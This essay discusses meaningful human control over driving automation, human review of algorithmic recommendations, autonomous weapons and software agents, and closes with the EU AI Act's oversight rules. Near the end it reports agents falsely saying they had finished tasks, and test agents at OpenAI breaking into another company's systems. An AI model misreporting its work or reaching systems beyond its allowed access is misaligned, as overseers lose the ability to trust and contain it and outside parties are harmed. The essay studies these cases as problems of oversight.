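Drivers of partly automated cars have to recognise a mistake and correct it within seconds. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver supervises. They excluded four other interviews, which were in German. Nordhoff had collected the interviews for earlier research, so the questions were about trust, safety and driving habits, not meaningful human control as such.

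Tesla's instructions make drivers responsible for the car, so the researchers treated the driver as the person to whom its behaviour should trace back. They looked for evidence that drivers knew they had to stay alert and keep their hands on the wheel, could take corrective action, and accepted responsibility. The counts below show how many drivers mentioned each point.

| What drivers said | Number of drivers |
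|---|---|
| They drove with both hands on the wheel | 39 |
| They drove with one hand on the wheel | 13 |
| Their use of their hands depended on which system was on | 16 |
| Their alertness depended on which system was on | 26 |
| Their readiness to correct the car depended on which system was on | 28 |
| They had to keep control and responsibility | 19 |

Nineteen drivers said that they had to keep control and responsibility, but the other 80 did not necessarily disagree, so these figures are not survey percentages.

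Drivers were generally more watchful with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they considered riskier, than with Autopilot on a motorway. One had grown comfortable enough to stop paying full attention on familiar roads. Another rested both hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car showed a prompt. Yet the drivers mostly knew what Tesla expected of them, and one said that a driver who blamed Autopilot would lose in court. Some thought automation made them more attentive, because they could watch the mirrors and the traffic ahead instead of constantly correcting the steering.

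Suryana and colleagues concluded that the two systems do not fully meet the conditions for meaningful human control. On tracking, drivers described emergency brakes that reacted to nonexistent obstacles and missed debris, and a blind-spot monitor whose camera did not work properly in bright sunlight. On tracing, the more confident drivers felt, the less prepared they were to intervene. Months of reliable performance can therefore leave a supervisor less able to respond when the system fails.

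This is good evidence that accepting responsibility does not keep people attentive, but weaker evidence about whether drivers understand their cars, because the researchers tested knowledge of Tesla's rules more than knowledge of the systems' limits. A driver can know that she must keep her hands on the wheel without knowing that low sun may blind a camera. Tesla had warned users of the beta version that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", but they could not tell from this warning when the system was likely to fail.

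Holding the driver responsible also needs defending, since a manufacturer cannot settle who deserves blame by writing it into the instructions. Supervising a car gives drivers too little to do for most of the journey, and Mecacci and colleagues add that taking back control then suddenly demands a great deal. If Tesla could foresee this, some of the responsibility for a late reaction belongs to the people who designed the driver's task. The interviews cannot show how much, because they record what drivers said about themselves. The researchers also recruited mostly through online groups for Tesla owners, who may be keener or better informed than other drivers.

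### Feeling in control

Drivers may also misjudge how much control they have. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared what 24 drivers did in a simulator with how much control they felt. The participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community in Delft. In virtual reality headsets, they steered along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles while others approached. They could not brake. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning, so the driver had to prevent it. The researchers had told participants beforehand that the system might make such mistakes.

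Each driver completed four trials with each of two kinds of steering. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation both push on the wheel all the time. In "traded control", the automation steers alone until the driver turns the wheel firmly enough, and then the driver steers alone. After every trial, drivers rated several things from 1 to 10, including how much control they felt and how responsible they felt.

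Drivers reacted much sooner with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations on average, and had more time left before a possible collision. The steering design therefore affected whether people could act in time. But drivers tended to report more control in trials where they reacted later, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One possible explanation is that feeling in control might make people complacent. Another is that a late reaction needs a bigger turn of the wheel, which may feel more like being in charge. Complacency cannot be the whole explanation, because shared control seemed to produce both quicker reactions and a stronger feeling of control.

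The researchers predicted 15 links between drivers' behaviour and their ratings but confirmed only one: the harder a driver and the car pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her. The car did not actually understand any driver, because it was following a prerecorded path.

Drivers also felt highly responsible with both kinds of steering, and neither how often they intervened nor how far they departed from the car's chosen path predicted how responsible they felt. George and colleagues suggest that people felt responsible because the researchers had told them they were, even though the system's faults may have limited what they could do. Tracing requires someone to be aware of her own responsibility, but this awareness seems easy to produce. A manufacturer may be able to create it with one sentence in a manual, so an investigator can infer very little from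 it about whether the driver could have prevented the crash.

The results of the two driving studies therefore bear on different questions:

| Result | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Tesla drivers knew the rules and expected to take the blame | Awareness of responsibility, which tracing requires |
| Tesla drivers who trusted a system more were less ready to intervene | Capacity to act, and so how much blame would be fair |
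| Simulator drivers reacted sooner with shared control | Capacity to act in time |
| Simulator drivers felt more in control when they reacted later | Perceived control only |
| Simulator drivers felt responsible with either kind of steering | Awareness of responsibility, but not whether blame would be fair |

George and colleagues accept that feeling in control does not prove that a person is in control. They present their results as preliminary evidence for a testing method, because the study had few participants, who were similar to one another, and the automation was much simpler than a real car's.

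### How often do people catch bad advice?

A person who reviews recommendations usually has more time than a driver, but is similarly tempted to defer to the machine. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, for decades. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 experiment in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and did less cross-checking when the automation was present. In 2020, researchers found that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

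Recent experiments also find the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect advice in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets' training may have helped them, but they differ from the public in many other ways. The experiment also did not test whether people notice when a machine fails to warn them, as happened with the car in the simulator.

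The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many offices use software that makes correction harder, for instance by letting staff approve a recommendation with one click but making them write a paragraph to reject it.

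Having a stake in the answer also helps people resist automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they knew little about and had no reason to care about, such as predicting whether a stranger would reoffend. When experts did something close to their real job, the studies found much weaker evidence of automation bias or none. This is encouraging for hospitals and courts, although experts who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than they are in their usual work.

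Judges are a useful test because they use such advice in real cases. According to *Man and machine* (2026), judges in one experiment followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, while several studies from 2025 found that people often overruled such recommendations. But overruling a system does not always correct it. In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's assessment made better predictions than people who did not, but worse predictions than the algorithm alone. Stevenson and Doleac found in 2024 that a defendant's race helped to predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and that Black defendants received longer sentences as a result. Another study, however, found a group of judges who consistently did better than the algorithm, so human review can work, but a court cannot assume that it will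 work with every judge.

The most important question is whether people intervene in the right cases, and the evidence on this conflicts. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a paper about college admissions, cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate. It also cites research in which staff were less inclined to follow a risk score when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Those staff must have had other information that made them suspicious. A reviewer who sees only the machine's own summary has no such information to compare it with.

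Public bodies often offer human review as a guarantee. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a public register of algorithms that includes Avola, a system that advises caseworkers. The register emphasises that caseworkers have the final say, which the paper calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". Caseworkers may believe that Avola merely applies the law, and so see no reason to doubt it. The paper describes this as a way human review could fail, but does not measure how often it happens.

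There is less evidence on whether extra time or training would solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping as the number of cases rises. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI system's answers, concludes that it is hard to help people who know the system is right most of the time. This makes sense because agreeing with such a system is usually correct, so reviewers get little practice at disagreeing.

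Habits can also change after an experiment would have ended. Stevenson (2018) found that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions when they began to receive a risk tool's recommendations, but gradually returned to their old habits. An organisation that wants to know how well its staff catch mistakes therefore has to keep measuring this.

### A caseworker's day

Simple arithmetic shows why the rate matters. In this invented example, a caseworker named Ruth reviews 120 recommendations about housing benefit in an eight-hour day, so she has four minutes for each. The software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and Ruth catches half of its mistakes. The number of wrong recommendations she approves each day is:

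cases × error rate × share of errors missed = 120 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 3

Over 220 working days, 660 wrong decisions go out with her signature.

Ruth will also sometimes overrule the software when it is right. If she does this in 2 per cent of the 114 correct cases, she adds about 2.3 wrong decisions a day. Claimants then receive about 5.3 wrong decisions a day, compared with 6 without any review. The agency can truthfully say that a human checked every case, but her checks have reduced the total number of errors by only about one in eight.

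The agency could change the software, the staffing or the way Ruth divides her time. The table counts only the wrong recommendations that caseworkers approve.

| Arrangement for 120 cases | Software errors a day | Share caught | Errors approved a day | Errors approved a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's present job | 6 | 50% | 3 | 660 |
| Better software, and Ruth stays as watchful | 2.4 | 50% | 1.2 | 264 |
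| Better software, and Ruth becomes less watchful | 2.4 | 20% | 1.9 | 422 |
| Two caseworkers, with eight minutes for each case | 6 | 80% | 1.2 | 264 |
| Ruth alone, with more time for doubtful cases | 6 | 68% | 1.9 | 418 |

Better software helps even if Ruth relaxes, but she then finds only about one mistake every two days and may start to doubt that she is needed. Doubling the staff works as well as the best version of the software upgrade, if people catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have twice as long.

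In the last arrangement, the software marks 24 of the 120 cases as doubtful, and those 24 contain four of the six errors. Ruth spends ten minutes on each and catches 90 per cent of their errors. She spends two and a half minutes on each of the others and catches a quarter of theirs. Her day is no longer than before, but she approves about 240 fewer wrong decisions a year. The weakness is that software can be wrong in cases it doesn't mark as doubtful. If most of the errors were in the unmarked cases, Ruth would spend half her day on the cases with fewer errors.

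Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, similarly recommends that when people review code written by AI systems, organisations should put that review where it can change the outcome and make it easy for reviewers to challenge the work. Jarmak also notes that a reviewer may look ineffective only because the interface didn't show the evidence she needed. Ruth might catch far more than half of the errors if her screen showed the claimant's original letter next to the recommendation.

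Ruth's decision must also take effect. Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that stops the work. If the payment system acted on the software's recommendation overnight and put her objections in a file, even a perfect detection rate would not help anyone.

### Who is responsible for the errors she signs?

If Ruth uses her four minutes well, she is probably not to blame for the three errors she misses each day. She knows some of her approvals are wrong, but not which ones, and she could not have found out in the time she had. She still owes claimants an honest account of what she checked.

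Suppose instead that Ruth spends the afternoon on her phone and approves everything without reading it. All six errors get through. Three would have got through even with a proper check, so a claimant whose benefit stopped may never learn whether such a check would have prevented it. But all six people were entitled to a proper check, and Ruth is to blame for failing to give them one, even if nobody can establish which losses her failure caused.

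Ruth's manager is in a different position because he chose the number of cases. If he knows the figures, he can predict about 660 wrong approvals a year from her desk. He cannot predict whom they will affect, but he can foresee the general kind of harm and has the power to reduce it. Whether he is to blame depends on whether the risk is reasonable, given what a second caseworker would cost, how badly a wrong refusal hurts people, how quickly an appeal corrects it, and how many mistakes the agency made before it had the software. If he could have prevented 240 errors a year just by rearranging Ruth's day and didn't, he has no good excuse for those errors.

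He may say he had no idea Ruth was missing so many wrong recommendations, but that excuse is weak because he could easily have found out. Each month he could add 40 recommendations he knows to be wrong to her caseload, count how many she catches, and remove them all before they affect anyone. If she catches 20, he knows she misses roughly half. Once the agency is able to run such a test, somebody is responsible for choosing not to run it.

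If the manager had done all he reasonably could, there might be nobody to blame for the remaining errors, as with the hospital director and her carefully tested pumps. The claimants would still be entitled to a quick appeal and their money.

One of Jarmak's rules for software teams is to assign responsibility only where control exists. Ruth's agency puts her name on each decision letter, although she chose neither the software nor the caseload. The agency could also record who set the target of 120 cases, what error rate that person expected, and when anyone last checked that rate. Because Ruth finds about 660 of the software's mistakes a year, she may be the first to notice a pattern, such as many of them involving people who recently changed their surname. If she can report it to someone with the authority to suspend those recommendations, she can prevent errors she would have missed when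 reviewing cases one at a time.

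## Can people control a system that acts without them?

The number of wrong decisions that leave Ruth's desk depends largely on choices other people made before her day began, such as which software to buy and how many cases to give her. A person might therefore control a system mainly, or even entirely, through what she decides before it starts. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this possibility most in relation to weapons that find and attack targets by themselves after launch, when nobody can recall them.

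### A human decision for every attack

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that people have a duty never to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force. A human must first determine that the force is morally and legally legitimate, "in each and every case". Asaro derives this duty from the human rights to life and due process. He thinks somebody has to consider whether a killing is justified before it happens, and that an automated process cannot do this. His objection would therefore apply even to a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. The duty would also bind police forces and border guards, and he suggests that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions to evict people, deport them or deny them healthcare.

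As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe Asaro's position, an operator must take a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. The timing matters because information about a battlefield goes out of date. A commander may know at noon that only soldiers are using a farmhouse, but by three o'clock a family may have taken shelter there. Asaro also wants the decision to be considered and informed, so pressing a button just before the attack would not be enough.

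Roorda, by contrast, thinks it is enough for the commander to follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to destroy any tank that comes down a certain road before dawn. Roorda could say that the commander has decided to attack those tanks without knowing how many will come. Asaro could answer that the commander has only decided to let a machine choose the targets.

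Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a position between the two. They accept Roorda's point that control can be remote, and add that rules help make people responsible, because whether someone is in control depends partly on the duties of her position. But they side with the critics about the weapons of 2018, which could not reliably tell civilians who had apparently joined the fighting from other civilians, especially in changing surroundings. A weapon of that kind would not be under meaningful human control if it could start an attack in such surroundings unsupervised. A future weapon might be, given better technology, better institutions and the right kind of operation.

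Roorda's procedures also depend on how much a commander can know. Saxon's questions about obeying the laws of war, switching off the weapon and enemy takeover make up only half of his list. A general must also consider:

1. The weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power, compared with those of weapons that humans operate, and whether civilians may be in the area.
2. Whether the mission may call for closer human supervision.
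3. How well the weapon's operators or monitors, if it has any, know the technology, the operation and the laws of war.

Nobody could settle all six questions in the hour before an attack, but some can be settled earlier. Testers can measure a weapon's accuracy and try to break into its software months in advance, but only recent information can show whether civilians are nearby. A general who relies on the testers is like the pilot who relies on mechanics and inspectors, and the testers may be to blame if a test was careless. If nobody can recall the weapon or switch it off, the general has to be surer of the answers to the other questions.

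A commander may also know everything on the list and still not regard the weapon's actions as his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the consequences. They think commanders need training and experience with these weapons as well as a legal duty.

### Limits on place, time and target

Wood (2026) argues that commanders can control even a weapon they cannot recall, by setting limits before launch. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits are operational, such as where the weapon may search and for how long. The commander can also specify what counts as a target, for instance by requiring several sensors to agree or by listing markings that rule out an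 attack.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to distinguish tanks from cars, but it cannot distinguish them from bulldozers or heavy farm vehicles. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night, when enemy tanks may be in the fields but farmers almost certainly will not. Wood compares it to a grenade, which cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the soldier who throws it has to judge beforehand whether using it there is acceptable.

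Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", in which people set a weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks control requires a human only in the policy loop, and that demanding direct control over each attack amounts to a ban in disguise. That demand would rule out missile defences that few people object to. Anti-tank mines also detonate without anyone making a fresh decision when a tank drives over them. Wood's charge doesn't apply to Asaro, who argues openly for a ban. It is fairer against people who present direct control as a condition that autonomous weapons might meet.

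Wood also thinks the tracking condition requires too much of machines. He imagines setting the thermostat in his office before a meeting with a colleague who may become ill in a cold room. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's health. If Wood forgets to allow for it, he fails his colleague, but he controls the thermostat throughout.

The two accounts are closer than this example suggests, because tracking applies to the whole socio-technical system. If Wood had turned up the heat, the room would have been warmer because of his colleague's condition, even though the thermostat had no information about it. Similarly, keeping an anti-tank weapon away from building sites makes the whole system respond to the reason for sparing bulldozer drivers. The remaining dispute is about careless users, who Wood says have control and exercise it badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could say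 instead that the system failed to track an important reason.

How much Wood's kind of control protects people is less clear. He says that someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over her weapon, though not over where each bullet lands, and that she is using it criminally. Yet he also requires users to know a weapon well enough to foresee, within reason, what it will do. These claims are consistent only if foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough. Such foresight may justify blaming her, but it does not protect the people her bullets might hit.

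Wood assumes that armed forces are trying to obey the law, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. His argument therefore does not answer Matthias, who was worried about machines that keep learning.

Wood thinks people can have less control over a system with a human in the loop than over one without. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which she offloads it. A commander who sends out an anti-tank weapon has to decide in advance what it should attack, who else might be there and what could go wrong. An analyst who receives targets from decision support software starts from its recommendations and may come to trust them more than her own judgement. She can then approve every strike without really deciding on any of them. Wood accepts that design and training can make a difference. His worry fits the account of the officer who spent about 20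 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. But a commander can also offload her will, for instance by accepting whatever search area her planning software suggests.

### What is the human there to do?

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", she prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing them excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", she has enough knowledge and control for a court to convict her fairly if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. This role concerns culpability more than the duty to explain. As a "moral agency enactor", she ensures that a moral agent makes life-and-death decisions.

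Limits set before launch can partly fulfil the second role, because a court could convict a commander who knowingly set reckless limits. They are less help with the first, since nobody can intervene if the weapon malfunctions in flight. Scholars disagree about whether anyone needs to play the third role. The philosopher Susanne Burri compares a lethal robot to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that deciding to kill someone involves more than verifying that he is a legitimate target. A soldier can recognise the value of an enemy's life and spare him even when the law would let her shoot.

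Amoroso and Tamburrini match the level of human control to what a weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, because they do not think one standard can suit every weapon. The first two levels in the table are their default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions.

| Level of human control | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A human selects the target and starts the attack. | Always |
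| A program suggests targets, and a human chooses among them. | Always |
| A program selects a target, and a human must approve it before the attack. | For targets that humans chose while planning, or for people and occupied vehicles in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| A program selects and attacks targets, and a human can stop it. | Only for defence against objects, such as incoming missiles |
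| A program selects and attacks targets without further human involvement. | Never |

Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a human has chosen the targets if the mission is narrow enough, as when she fires several missiles at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But Britain's Brimstone missile can also search a "kill box", an area where its operator believes there are valid targets. The missile then determines which objects to hit, so Amoroso and Tamburrini think a link is missing between the operator's decision and the attack. They call this a borderline case. The Royal Air Force itself had an earlier Brimstone modified so that humans could select the targets, because the original did not fit its rules of engagement in Afghanistan. Israel's Harpy raises greater concern. It can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar, and in that time the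 enemy may move a radar next to a school.

In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), Elke Schwarz doubts that people can exercise moral judgement at a machine's speed. The post appeared on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross but does not state the organisation's position. She argues that people working with fast machines tend to use quick, automatic reasoning, which ignores missing evidence and fits fragments into a familiar story. Some defensive weapons detect, evaluate and respond to a threat within seconds, which leaves little time for any other kind. Schwarz adds that artificial intelligence can use only what somebody has turned into data, and that friendship and enmity are harder to label than chairs and cats.

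Her points about speed and automatic reasoning are a problem for Asaro, because deciding shortly before an attack is of little use if nobody has time to think. They may even support Wood's view, since his commander can deliberate the day before. But her point about data is a problem for Wood as well, because a commander sets limits using a picture of the area that other people assembled earlier from whatever was easy to record. The commander's map may, for example, show every road but not the drain where villagers hide during shelling.

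Miller (2025) would prohibit weapons that no human can override. He argues that only people can understand moral principles and act for their sake. A machine can at best follow a substitute, such as a rule to shoot only at armed, two-legged figures in light blue uniforms with nobody nearby. Miller doubts that any such rule could capture the principles of military necessity and proportionality, whose application depends on what is at stake in a particular battle. He also finds it hard to see why anyone would design a weapon without an override when they could include one. One possible reason is that an override needs a communication link, which an enemy can attack, as Sparrow noted.

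Miller would allow some weapons that select and attack targets while a human can stop them. The easiest case to justify is one where the operator has the time and information to judge each attack. In a mass attack by enemy aircraft, the operator may be unable to judge every target but still able to decide whether to start the defence and when to stop it. The hardest case is a single fast attacker that threatens a huge number of civilians, when firing at it may kill other civilians nearby. The operator could physically stop the weapon but could not make an informed judgement about whether to do so. Miller thinks using the weapon might be justified even then. But the operator's override is almost a formality, and she has little more control than a person who presses a button when a light comes on. Any justification has to come from the stakes and from the commanders' earlier decision to use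 the weapon, which brings Miller's position close to Wood's.

### Responsible together

Miller also proposes an account of collective responsibility for weapons. In his example, a soldier reports that a man seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm this from drone pictures, their commander gives an order, and an operator fires. Each acts believing that together they will achieve a shared end. Each is therefore responsible for his own action and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

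Joint responsibility helps with the problem of many hands, since nobody can escape it by saying they did only part of the job. But it cannot create blame when everyone has a good excuse. If the programmers knew that a weapon mistook tractors for armoured vehicles and the commander did not, calling their responsibility joint does not give the commander that knowledge, even if they were all working towards the same end.

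Miller's suggestion about institutions is more useful here. An army can design roles that give specific people a joint duty to prevent a certain harm, and he thinks this can create moral responsibilities that nobody had before. For instance, the army could require a programmer and an officer to sign off together on where the weapon may fly. Miller would also consider making a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome, including members who only failed to stop or report the others, with heavier punishments for commanders than for their subordinates.

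### One search, five changes

In this invented case, Colonel Sen has six anti-tank drones like the weapon Wood describes. They cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, and nobody can recall them. A scout sees six tanks enter a valley that the army has cleared of civilians. Sen orders an attack on those tanks, and the drones strike within a minute. Even Asaro might accept this, because Sen has judged a particular attack just before it happens.

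Now suppose nobody has seen any tanks, but Sen has good intelligence that some will cross the valley tonight. She sends the drones to search it for 20 minutes. Wood could accept this too. Asaro would object that no human has judged the particular attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would say a link is missing, as with the kill box, and Miller would want an override. Each variation below changes one thing about this 20-minute search.

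**Time.** Sen lets the drones search for nine hours, until the middle of the morning. Her information about the valley now has to stay true for 27 times as long. A farmer may return with his tractor at dawn to save his crop. Wood would probably say that Sen still controls the drones, but that she needs evidence about the morning as well as the night and is reckless without it.

**Place.** Sen extends the search area by a kilometre, and it now includes a site where civilians are building a road at night. Wood thinks it would probably be unacceptable to use such a weapon near an active construction site. If Sen knows about the site and a drone kills a bulldozer driver, she is to blame. But if work began that afternoon and the report reached her headquarters an hour after launch, she may have an excuse. The army would then have to ask whether it had assigned anyone to keep her map current and,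 if so, whom.

**Target.** She programs the drones to attack armed soldiers as well as tanks. Limits on place and time, such as choosing an empty valley, can keep civilians away from the drones, but enemy soldiers there may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight. A tank crew can surrender too, so the original search already carried some risk of attacking people who had stopped fighting. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a human to approve each attack on a person, so that someone checks whether the target is still fighting.

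Sen adds an override, a radio link that lets an operator call off any attack. If the operator gets clear pictures 30 seconds before each strike, she may notice a white flag, and Miller could accept the arrangement. If she gets only three seconds, and several drones find targets at once, she may be little more than another person to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object in either case, since they allow this level of control only for defence.

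Sen lets the drones keep learning how to identify tanks as they search. They still search the same valley for the same 20 minutes, but she no longer knows what they will treat as a target. Wood would exclude such a weapon, and Miller's defence of learning weapons is strongest for those that cannot learn during a mission.

### Can an agent follow every instruction and still go wrong?

Software agents raise a similar problem in offices. An agent plans the steps of a task and carries them out, for instance by sending emails or changing a calendar. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, published in September 2026, describes the leader of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour. She would lose most of the benefit of using it if she had to approve every action, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she might not notice a problem until the harm was done.

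The agent also declines meetings for her. Suppose 40 people ask to see her in one week, and half of them are students. Her instructions are to protect existing appointments and turn down requests that come too late to fit around them. Students often ask at short notice, so the agent declines 15 of their requests but only three of the others. Every refusal follows her instructions, and so her proximal reasons. But the refusals conflict with a distal reason, her commitment to supervising her students, because they stop her from seeing most of the students who asked.

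A human assistant might have picked up this commitment by working in the group, and the leader could have checked whether he understood it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that people cannot rely on agents to learn commitments in the same way, so they should state their distal reasons in advance in a "normative agenda". The agenda sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must ask a human. This leader might use her agenda to rank supervision above press interviews, forbid the agent to forward unpublished manuscripts, and require it to consult her before it refuses a student a second time. She then checks the agent's records against the agenda and corrects any mistakes or omissions in what she wrote.

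The agenda provides a practical test of tracking, because the agent tracks her reasons if its behaviour changes appropriately when the agenda changes. If she gives supervision a higher priority and the agent keeps turning away the same students, it fails. The paper also responds to Veluwenkamp's worry that reasons everyone shares cannot link a system to one person. The reasons in the agenda are hers because of her roles. Other people may also have reason to care about these students, but she is their supervisor.

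The paper revises tracing by basing it on "strict moral answerability", which means that if the agent causes a harm the leader's role required her to guard against, she owes an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for a harm she had no chance to foresee. The paper follows its co-author Maximilian Kiener in replying that the leader had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. A student who lost his supervision can therefore ask her why. She is not open to blame if she can show that the agenda was right or that she had a good excuse for a mistake in it.

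The provider may also owe an explanation, for instance if the agent ignored a clear instruction. The paper argues that each can be fully accountable, because one person's responsibility does not reduce another's. The paper claims to close only the accountability gap.

The paper concedes that an agenda could also create an illusion of control. A company might write impressive documents and keep complete logs without changing anything its agents do. Reading the logs takes time, and the logs may be wrong. The paper cites a study of agents in live use that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. The paper concludes that people should postpone high-risk uses of agents if developers cannot yet build ones that meet its requirements.

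Because the method relies on learning from mistakes, it also works better for harms that can be put right than for those that can't. The research leader can apologise to her students on Friday and correct the agenda for Monday. But Colonel Sen may learn from an inspection that her drones mistake tractors for tanks only after they have killed a farmer.

### The California suit

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

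The allegation places responsibility on the people who set the conditions for the test. It does not imply that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack or watched it happen. Dan, the drunk driver, was likewise responsible because of what he did before he got into the car. OpenAI also built the agents and put them to work itself, so it cannot easily shift the duty to explain onto a separate provider or customer.

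Much depends on whether OpenAI could foresee the general kind of harm, in this case that agents in a test like this one might reach systems outside the test. If OpenAI had reason to expect this, it had reason to set up barriers outside the agent, such as limits on the networks the agent can use. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* calls this external containment.

Even if California won, the judgment might not identify an individual who met the tracing condition. Suppose the engineers knew the barriers were weak but reasonably thought the managers had accepted the risk, while the managers reasonably thought the engineers had tested the barriers. A court might still hold the company liable, but knowledge and responsibility would be divided between the engineers and the managers as they were between the programmers and the commanders.

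The number of agents makes the case harder. The independent evaluator METR found that hundreds had joined the attack. Someone may set sensible limits for each agent without considering what the agents could do together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* leaves systems of interacting agents for later work.

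## Do laws require meaningful control or only a human in the loop?

Most current rules on human oversight require more than a person in the loop but less than tracking and tracing. They usually require someone competent who can intervene, but they rarely guarantee that person enough time. None of the rules below requires the same person to both understand the system and feel responsible for it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

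The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses claims for welfare benefits or decides which emergency patients doctors see first. It excludes military systems. Its main rule on oversight, *Article 14* in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers (the companies that put a system on the market) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

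1. understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

The duty to make a system's limits understandable corresponds to half of the tracing condition. A supplier that knew Herbert's hiring software was biased and kept quiet would be denying him the understanding that Article 14 is meant to give him. But Article 14 would not help him if nobody had discovered the bias, so the articles of the Act that require providers to examine their data for bias matter as much to him.

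The powers to override and stop the system resemble the "capacity to comply" that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci added to tracing in 2021. But an overseer is not required to meet the other half of tracing, which is knowing that other people may fairly blame her for what the system does.

Article 14 is further from tracking. It is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in foreseeable ways, and the provider defines that purpose. When Millbrook's software put quick, minor complaints first, this could count under the Act as a risk to patients' health, but not as a failure to follow the reasons the doctors and the health authority had agreed on.

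*Article 26* in the European Commission's text covers deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep its logs for at least six months, which helps an investigator trace a decision back to the people behind it. But it also preserves a deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities". The wording does not settle whether Ruth's agency may give her 120 cases a day. The agency could argue that it is free to set her workload, and a claimant's lawyer could reply that four minutes a case does not give her the necessary support.

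The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate.

Inspectors can check for a stop button much more easily than they can check whether an overseer "remains aware" of her own bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does too little about the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. Companies may also offer only paperwork as proof of oversight. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act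 deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, teams asked for such proof tend to point to an organisational chart.

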